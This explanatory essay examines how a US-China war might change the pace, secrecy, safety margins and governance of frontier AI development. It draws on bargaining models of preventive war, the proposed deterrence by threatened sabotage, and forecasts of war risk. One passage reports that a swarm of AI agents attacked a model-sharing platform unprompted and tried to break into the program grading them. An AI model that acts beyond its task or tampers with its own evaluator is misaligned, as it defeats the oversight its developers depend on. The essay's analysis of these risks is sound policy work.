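# AI development during a great-power war: effects on pace, secrecy, safety and governance

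## What a great-power war means and where the AI race stands in peacetime

A great-power war here means a war between the states that lead in artificial intelligence, above all the United States and China, while they are building systems at least as capable as people. Such a war could speed up AI development or slow it by cutting off the supply of chips. It could also move the work into secret programmes, change how much risk governments accept, and end agreements between the two sides. No such war has happened, so the evidence is indirect and comes from formal models, forecasts, the record of earlier wars, and the smaller conflicts of 2022 to 2026. The two countries already compete hard over AI in peacetime, so any effect of war has to be measured against that competition.

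### Terms

A great power is a state with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals. Scholars have no standard list of great powers. *Great power conflict*, a profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes the United States, China, Russia and India. It leaves out Japan, Brazil, Pakistan and the European states as less likely to shape the long-term future.

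Great-power war means direct, sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more such states. The profile's forecast uses a threshold common in conflict research, at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, and requires one or more of the four countries on each side. Russia's invasion of Ukraine does not qualify, despite an estimated one million killed or wounded, because Ukraine is not a great power. The skirmishes between Chinese and Indian soldiers in 2020–21 killed too few people to qualify. The threshold is still low enough that a naval clash could pass it in a day and leave AI laboratories almost untouched if the two governments then contained the fighting, which is why the definition above also requires the fighting to be sustained.

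Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the projects that build them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though some definitions set the bar much higher. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can use every interface open to a person working at a computer. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is therefore not a forecast of when powerful AI in this sense will arrive.

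Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. If it fails badly enough, the result may be loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. Racing means choosing speed over caution because a rival might get there first. Companies can compete for years without racing in this sense, as long as none of them cuts its testing short. Racers hope to gain, or fear that a rival will gain, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Whether AI can give anyone such a lead is an open question.

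### War before, during and after the building of advanced AI

A war that ended before anyone came close to AGI would affect AI mostly through its aftermath of ruined factories, changed alliances, and institutions shaped by the winners. A war that began after one side had advanced AI would instead raise the questions of whether those systems gave that side a decisive strategic advantage and how a weaker opponent with nuclear weapons would respond.

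The subject here is a great-power war fought while AI systems are still being built. In such a war, both sides have unfinished models whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, and each has to guess how close the other is to finishing. Their governments make, or at least influence, the decisions about what to train, how long to test it and when to use it.

These cases can overlap, since a war could begin well before AGI and last until someone builds it. Work on building AGI has arguably begun already. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

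### What tension does without war

Hostility between great powers produces some of the effects of war before any fighting starts. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. Soviet leaders kept investing in biological weapons for decades after signing the 1972 convention against them. Tension also hurts cooperation on unrelated matters. In 2022, China left climate talks with the United States in protest at American conduct over Taiwan. 80,000 Hours argues from this record that tense relations could lead countries to neglect safety to develop a technology faster. The analogy with AI is loose in one respect, because governments ran the nuclear and biological programmes from the start, while private companies build most frontier AI and sell it to the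 public.

It follows that war would not cause all the haste and secrecy in a wartime AI programme. The effect of war is only the difference between what happens and what rivalry would have brought about anyway. In June 2026, in peacetime, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. The department cited national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Had a similar order come a week after a naval battle with China, most observers would have called it a wartime measure.

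### Who leads, and by how much

American companies lead at the AI frontier in late 2026. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto judges that two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate and that others will struggle to catch up. Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also compete, and Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Private capital funds much of the American effort. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record.

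Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that the true gap is probably wider because Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds about two months to the gap to account for this. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

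The American lead over China is smaller than the difference in resources would suggest. Leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute (the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run models) as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The think tank IFP calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage should yield a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is roughly 6.5 months shorter, which IFP attributes to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. One distillation campaign by Alibaba ran to 151 million exchanges. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers also gain in other ways, for instance by buying training data months later at a fraction of the price, by learning of techniques that others have already proved, and by theft.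 IFP had little evidence to calibrate its estimate, so the split between compute and copying is rough. If it is even roughly right, China's place in the race depends heavily on access to American models and foreign data centres, and a war would probably close off much of that access.

The same gap in months also represents more progress than it used to. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI now helps with the work. WPXI reported the finding in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the rest of the American frontier has sped up to a similar degree, a seven-month lead now represents about twice as much progress as it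 did in 2025. Large wars have often lasted years, long enough at this pace for several generations of models to appear.

A country can lead in AI models without leading in power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to "lead in AI" when one country may have the best model and another the most factories, vehicles and hospitals that use AI. Even the country with the best model needs minerals, components, energy, engineers and supply lines to build drones. Bauschard asks whether any given advantage works outside benchmark tests, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will survive the next model release. These questions matter more in war than in peacetime, because a long war tests industrial depth. They also give reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would bring a decisive strategic advantage. His objection is weaker against systems that could themselves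 speed up research and manufacturing, but he replies that if AI became strong enough to outweigh every other factor, its owners might not be able to control it.

### Oversight and the language of winning

Observers disagree about how far the US government controls these companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of "unencumbered" firms in an outright race for market share and investors' money. President Donald Trump wrote on 14 September 2026 that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). The two descriptions are compatible. The June order to Anthropic shows that officials can act abruptly when they choose to, but at the end of November Amodei was still asking for a standing law that would require independent testing of frontier models.

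There is not even agreement on which level of government should set such rules. At a July 2025 event titled "Winning the AI Race", Trump called for a federal framework that would override state AI laws, according to Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Meanwhile, the security agencies have their own dealings with the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to work on offensive cyber operations.

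American officials and executives often describe AI as a contest with one winner. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology executives had promoted this story for years and that it serves their interests. The government has adopted it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. Even Anthropic, which is cautious about safety, has set out two scenarios for 2028 that differ in whether the United States defends its compute advantage or lets China catch up. "War" is a metaphor here, but a government that already believes the winner takes everything needs little persuading to race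 once real fighting begins.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had held that slowing was impossible, because autocracies would continue even if democracies slowed down.

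Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

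Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the essay and promised evaluators the same access. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

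Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because a Chinese lead would put Beijing in a position to dominate them militarily. He therefore also asks for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. ChinaTalk sees less of a conflict, because if American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have six months less of new material to copy, and the balance between them might hardly change. Karpf objects that the head of the company now winning the race should not set the race's speed.

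Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that "guardrails" were possible, but that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would not come about (Business Day, *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks*, 2026). He added that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. But Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reports that lawmakers of both parties pressed for action, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who discussed legislation on catastrophic risks. China's Foreign Ministry called for cooperation over confrontation and rejected attempts to curb the country's technology.

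AI companies have still shown some restraint. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also called for a law barring a much more capable model from helping to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He still opposes a full pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

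Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, if every American company were to wait as long. That is roughly the scale of caution on offer in peacetime, from a company that believes it is ahead and a government that has not forced it to hurry. War would bear on it through six channels:

- Compute: fighting, blockade or sabotage could cut the supply of chips and power, and might hurt one side far more than the other.
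- State control: governments could direct the companies' work or take it over, where the US government now intervenes case by case.
- Secrecy: the most advanced projects could shut out independent evaluators and foreign staff, and stop publishing.
- Safety margins: leaders who fear defeat may accept a higher chance of losing control of a system in return for having it sooner.
- Military use: commanders could send AI systems into combat before anyone has finished testing them.
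- Agreements: US-China talks on AI could break down, although the end of a war might also open the way to new rules.

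## How competition over AI could itself lead to war

The United States and China might go to war because of AI if one government came to believe that the other was about to build something that would leave it helpless. A war might also begin over a dispute that has little to do with AI and disrupt AI development as a side effect. No government has yet gone to war because it feared a rival's AI. The concern rests on a formal model of why wars happen, a few older wars that seem to fit the model, and arguments about what AI will be able to do.

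### Why war needs an explanation

War destroys lives, money and territory that both sides would like to keep, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states dividing $100. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than war would. Such settlements also exist when one side is stronger, but they give that side more. If state A would win with probability p, and fighting would lose A and B the equivalent of shares a and b of the prize, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between p − a and p + b. The result requires a prize that the states can divide and leaders who do not seek risk.

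In the bargaining model of war, the hope of gain does not by itself explain a war, because a government that expects to gain from fighting could demand roughly the same gain in negotiations and avoid the losses of war. Something must also prevent the two sides from reaching an agreement.

Fearon finds two obstacles that could stop even rational leaders from reaching a settlement. One is that each government has private information about its own forces and resolve, and reason to bluff about them. If both states in the example felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good settlement but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. Fearon also considers prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but thinks they are a weaker explanation for war because states can usually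 trade one issue against another.

AI could make the problem of private information worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that existing tests measure its abilities poorly. Satellite images can show a data centre's approximate capacity, but the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that they do not show which algorithms it is running. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its military networks. Both sides could then expect to win. Most arguments that competition over AI could lead to war, however, depend on the commitment problem.

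### The commitment problem

Suppose one state is growing stronger and promises not to exploit its strength later, so that its rival will stay peaceful in the meantime. No court or police force can enforce the promise. Once the state is stronger, it can demand more, and the rival will have to give way because fighting will be a worse option than it is today. The rival can foresee this while it still has a fair chance of winning. If it expects the terms it would have to accept later to be worse than a war now, it attacks.

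This is preventive war, which can happen even if neither side misjudges the other and the weakening state does not expect an attack. In Fearon's account, that state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

A worked example shows how much depends on the size of the shift. A state has an even chance of winning a war today but would lose the equivalent of 0.2 of the prize by fighting, so war now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to it. Its rival is building an AI system that will change the odds. The period before the system is ready accounts for 0.1 of the prize's total value, and the period afterwards for 0.9.

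If the rival's AI will cut the state's chance of winning to 0.1, a later war would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to the state, so the rival could then force it to accept nothing. The most the rival can offer to keep the peace is the whole prize until the system is ready, which is worth only 0.1 to the state. Attacking now is worth 0.3, so the state attacks.

If the chance will fall only to 0.45, a later war would still be worth 0.25, so the rival would have to keep offering at least that much. Peace is then worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and the state does not attack. The break-even chance is about 0.42. The two cases differ only in how powerful the AI is expected to be.

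Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². The rising state's chances of victory now and later are p₁ and p₂, δ is the weight given to each period relative to the one before, and c is the other state's cost of war as a multiple of the prize's value per period. In the example, δ is 0.9 and c is 2, so the right-hand side is 0.02. The condition holds if AI is decisive, because the left-hand side is then 0.31. If AI is not decisive, the left-hand side is slightly below zero and the condition fails.

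The risk of war also depends on the cost of fighting and the speed of the shift in power. If war cost the state more than 0.4 of the prize, fighting now would be worth less than 0.1, and no shift in power could make it attack. Nuclear weapons keep the peace partly by raising the cost of war. But that cost is relative to the stakes, so leaders who thought their country's independence was in danger would give the same destruction less weight. If the time before the shift counted for more than 0.3 of the total, the rival could always prevent war by making concessions now. Very rapid progress in AI would leave too little time for those concessions to be enough.

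The historical evidence for preventive war is suggestive but mixed. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made them more willing to risk war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to his article, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's model can therefore help identify when starting a war over AI would make sense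 to one side, but not how likely that war would be.

It also implies that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away part of what is making it stronger. In classical European balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. The equivalent for AI would be to share models, chips or control over their use. The American debate mostly favors the opposite, and even Amodei is asking for tighter controls on chips.

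### The case for a preventive attack

The commitment problem is most severe if states are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that breaks a treaty ordinarily loses trade and allies, but by definition nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. One analyst's guess, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, is that a sole possessor of superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. The essay suggests that promises could be made believable by reliable lie detection for leaders, or by an AI trained to refuse to help its own country dominate others. A rival government would still need a way to check that either one was genuine.

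In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) turn this reasoning against people who want the United States to race. For the sake of argument, they accept those people's assumptions that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments understand this. They add that superintelligence could be decisive only if it could undermine nuclear deterrence and brought a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. A nuclear-armed rival that expected both would see the project as a threat to its survival and would have to attack before it was complete.

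They allow three exceptions in which a state could race without much danger of war: its rivals do not grasp the importance of superintelligence, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals believe they can win the race themselves. But the argument for racing already assumes that rivals are well informed, and a project on this scale would be hard to hide. If rivals think they can win, the race must be close, and the United States might lose it. Chinese models are only months behind, so the belief that the race is still winnable may be helping to keep the peace today, but a sudden jump in the American lead would weaken that belief.

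Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might still attack a nuclear power, though this looks close to suicidal, if it hoped to keep the war small. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons to destroy enough chip factories and data centres to erase its rival's lead, and then rely on the shared fear of nuclear war to stop the fighting. A non-nuclear attack might tempt leaders more because it seems less likely to bring full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman also note that Amodei had earlier called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing have reason to take this as a warning.

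Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that any government would attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over work that looks harmless from outside. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a runaway form of the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei.

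Leaders are less likely to dismiss the idea now than they were a few years ago. Trump's talk of winning AI gives foreign governments reason to plan for the possibility that he means it. But it is mainly the country that is behind that has a motive for a preventive attack, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### Whether AI would be decisive

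Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon rejected the premise that AI would create such a large shift in power. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that the nuclear age is defined by a state's ability to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To overcome this deterrent, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike or build an almost perfect defence against them.

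Fearon thinks both are very unlikely, however intelligent the AI system is. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation in realistic conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to retaliate, such as small nuclear devices smuggled into a city in advance. He suggests that only something like mass mind control would let an attacker be sure of success.

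In the worked example, a state that can still destroy its rival's cities cannot be forced into a settlement that gives it nothing. Its prospects therefore fall only modestly, and a preventive war is not worth fighting.

Fearon's argument is strongest where a country's survival is at stake. He accepts that AI could help a state take or hold territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent, and he mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Such a regional advantage falls well short of world domination, but it could still give the weaker side a reason to fight over Taiwan sooner. He also expects countries to respond to any weakening of their nuclear deterrent with new weapons and riskier postures, which would create further dangers.

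Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that intelligence and speed both have limits in conventional war. Opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended in disaster if the Allies had recognised it sooner. A more intelligent planner could have chosen the best gamble available but could not have made it safe. Speed helps less than it seems because enemies adapt. In Ukraine, both sides responded to the spread of drones with jamming and nets. Weisiger adds that winning battles does not guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

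These replies rest on experience of war between people, and a believer in superintelligence can answer that such experience is a poor guide. Rendall and colleagues compare people asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that it is hard to discuss policy usefully if AI can be assumed to have any power that physics permits. On that assumption, he argues, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere, and racing would make little sense because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. He also gives specific reasons why disarming a nuclear power would stay hard, while the case for a decisive advantage usually relies on inventions that nobody can yet describe. In the case of a nuclear-armed country with well-protected forces, his argument is more persuasive.

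Yet a war could start even if he is right, because the decision to attack depends on what leaders believe, as Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A government that expects its deterrent to fail has the same motive to attack even if that expectation is wrong. Weisiger similarly concludes that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its effects. American rhetoric about winning the AI competition spreads such claims.

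Mueller also notes that Chinese leaders may see little to gain from a preventive attack. They might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, copying the results through espionage and then deploying the technology more widely. An attack would destroy the source of what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. The fast-follower strategy makes sense only if China expects to catch up after AGI arrives, and those who believe AGI would confer a decisive advantage deny that it could.

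### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Governments have options between doing nothing and starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect powerful states to threaten sabotage against any project that seems close to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. According to the center's summary in AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that built and controlled superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security, and one that lost control of it could endanger everybody, so rivals have a reason to interfere in either case.

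The threats would rise in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that under MAIM a state would instead disrupt a rival's project before it was finished, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. The threat could deter even if nobody proved who had carried out an attack, because the builders would still expect to lose their work.

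Critics have asked what would trigger the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at AI systems that carry out AI research entirely on their own. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line, since no rival has taken down the US power grid even though the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a severe response. But AI already does much of the work inside leading laboratories, so the shift to full autonomy may be gradual. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside how much the remaining human researchers contribute.

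States may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis argues that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks of crossing the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they had better ways of inspecting each other's work.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different problem. A government threatened with sabotage may as well continue its programme, because it would lose about as much by stopping as it would if the sabotage succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still be useful because the rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it continued. This is a more modest claim than deterrence, since it describes a way to slow a determined rival while tension between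 the two governments rises.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if large AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of missiles, and every dispute over AI would carry a risk of open war. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mueller lists hardening, concealment and spare capacity among the ways to prevent an attack, because a rival has less reason to strike if it expects to fail. The two recommendations conflict, and which is safer depends on whether a rival that lost hope of sabotage would give up or turn to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might then prefer preventive war.

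They also concede that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, but they attribute this danger to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is partly right, since governments already spy on each other's computer networks and prepare to disrupt them, and agreed limits might make this less dangerous. But a doctrine that treats sabotage as normal could also make leaders quicker to use it. Mueller notes that an attack small enough to stay anonymous will probably do limited damage. To stop a large programme for good, a state would have to do something its victim could hardly overlook.

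### When such a war would start

The motive for a preventive attack is strongest when a rival seems close to superintelligence but has not yet built it. Years earlier, leaders have little reason to feel threatened and can rely on espionage, trade restrictions or faster research of their own. Once the rival has a decisive system, an attack would fail. A war over AI would therefore interrupt development while the builders were still testing systems more capable than any before.

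It is unclear whether a faster race would make this period safer. Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees the main danger in a long stretch of uncertainty before AGI, when governments have to guess at each other's progress. A faster and more open race might reduce the risk of miscalculation. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is itself a danger because it encourages laboratories to cut corners. The bargaining model gives some support to both views, because a shorter period leaves less time to attack but also less time to negotiate and offer concessions.

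Anyone estimating the chance of a great-power war during the building of advanced AI therefore can't treat the two events as independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of war is normally 1% a year and that the final approach to superintelligence lasts three years. If the events were unrelated, the chance of a war in those years would be about 3%. If the approach itself tripled the yearly risk, it would be almost 9%. In light of the dispute over decisive advantage, the real adjustment should be small if leaders come to share Fearon's view and large if they believe that the first to reach superintelligence will rule the rest.

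AI could also make war more likely even if no one had a reason to attack a laboratory. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Mueller notes that even if such a war began over the island's political status, either side might attack the other's AI industry to pressure its government or weaken its economy.

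## How likely a great-power war is while advanced AI is being built

The main forecasts put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at between about one in five and one in three. If that risk is spread evenly over the years, war is about 5–7% likely during a five-year period of AI development and 10–14% likely during a ten-year one. AI could raise these figures if it gives governments a motive for preventive war. The figures also depend on what counts as a war, because some forecasts cover any clash that kills a hundred people and others only a war that kills ten million.

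### Two wars a century

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, which 80,000 Hours converts into a 2% chance of war each year. If the chance stayed at 2%, the probability of at least one war in 80 years would be 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%, so the 80 years after 1945 had only a 20% chance of passing without one. Some scholars count the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other until 1953, as a great-power war. At the same 2% rate, the peace that followed it still had only a 23% chance.

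Researchers disagree about how to interpret those decades. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in his book *Only the Dead* that states have not become less ready to fight, so the long peace may have been luck. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think the risk fell after the Second World War and has stayed low.

80,000 Hours considers four possible reasons for a lasting fall in great-power war. Nuclear weapons make war between countries that have them far more destructive. Democracies almost never fight each other, and about half of all countries are now democracies, compared with under a tenth in 1945. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, so a war would disrupt much more trade. International bodies such as the United Nations give rivals a place to negotiate. The spread of democracy offers little reassurance about a war involving China or Russia,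 because neither is a democracy. Nuclear deterrence is probably the best of the four explanations, but advanced AI might weaken it.

Great-power wars are too rare for the record to settle the dispute. On several occasions during the Cold War, peace seems to have depended on a few people making the right decision under stress, which fits the view that the world was lucky. The data on smaller wars are also incomplete. Correlates of War, the dataset most researchers use, begins in 1816 with only 23 states, almost all European.

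An observer who is unsure which side is right can assign a probability to each view and update it on the record of peace. Suppose the observer starts out 65% confident that the risk is still 2% a year and 35% confident that it has fallen to 0.4%. Eighty years of peace had a 20% chance under the first view and a 73% chance under the second. Updating on this evidence with Bayes' rule lowers the observer's confidence in the first view to about 34% and raises confidence in the second to about 66%.

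Averaging the two views with these new weights gives about a 21% chance of war in the next 27 years and 44% in the next 77. Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, also adjusted the historical rate for a possible decline and in 2023 got almost the same figures, 22% by 2050 and 45% by 2100. The starting weights are a matter of judgement. Starting with 80% confidence in constant risk would give 27% for the next 27 years, and starting with 40% would give 15%.

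### Forecasts to 2050

Clare's overall estimate is higher than this calculation, at about a one in three chance before 2050. It covers a war between any of the profile's four great powers that passes the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Clare reached it by judgement, weighing the historical rate against current tensions and other people's forecasts.

In June 2023, aggregated predictions gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, 19% for China and India before 2035, and 20% for the United States and Russia before 2050. If the three wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 46%. A lower estimate is reasonable if the same tensions drive more than one of them.

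Some of these wars would affect AI more than others. A war between China and India would not directly involve American laboratories, and Russia is not a leading developer of frontier models. Only part of Clare's one-in-three estimate therefore covers a war between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a much stricter question, *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* In 2026, about 3,300 forecasters put the chance at 22% to 25%. Manifold, a rival site, reproduces the full definition in its question *When will "World War Three" start?* The countries involved must have at least 30% of world economic output or 50% of world population, and the war must kill at least 10 million people. The United States and China together produce about a third of world output, so a war between them could meet the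 first condition without other countries joining. But if they fought over Taiwan for a year and 200,000 people died, the war would not count.

This forecast rose from 20% in March 2023 to 31% in late 2024, more than changes in the world seem to justify. The later figure appeared beside a related Metaculus question, *If there is a WW3, what longitude will it start in?* Because of this swing, and because nobody can yet check how accurate such long-range forecasts are, the exact number probably deserves little weight.

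The definition of war matters even more. In March 2023, Metaculus users gave a 20% chance of World War Three before 2050, but a 50% chance of a war between any two of the ten largest military spenders by about 2048. A commenter on the forum essay *War between the US and China* objected to using questions about the top ten spenders as evidence about the United States and China, since the top ten also include Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. The commenter estimated a 10–20% chance of a serious US-China war by 2050.

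### Taiwan

Forecasters see Taiwan as the most likely place for a great-power war to begin. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 49% chance that fighting between the United States and China would kill at least 100 people before 2050 (*Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China…*, 2021). They gave a 70% chance that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill that many, almost unchanged from 68% in June 2023.

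A hundred deaths is far below any normal threshold for war. The forecasts also suggest that most US-China clashes would stay limited. Even if every world war in the 22% forecast began with such a clash, fewer than half of the clashes in the 49% forecast would grow into a world war (22/49 is about 45%). This comparison is rough, since only 87 people answered the question about US-China deaths.

A question with a shorter time range better matches the years in which companies may build AGI. In September 2025, 124 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9.5% chance to *By 2030, will at least 10,000 Americans die in a single year…* (2021), which requires all the deaths to come from the same conflict. Few conflicts other than a war with another great power could kill that many Americans in a year. The forecast is equivalent to about 2.3% a year, roughly twice the rate implied by the question on World War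 Three.

Foreign-policy experts are even more pessimistic. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026) reports that 70% of them expect China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% in the previous year's survey and 50% the year before that.

The 70% on Metaculus is an estimate of how likely an event is, while the survey's 70% is the share of respondents who think an event will happen. That share can change a great deal when opinions hardly move. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of an attack rose from 45% to 55%, the share expecting one would go from zero to 100%.

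### Estimates that cover both war and AGI

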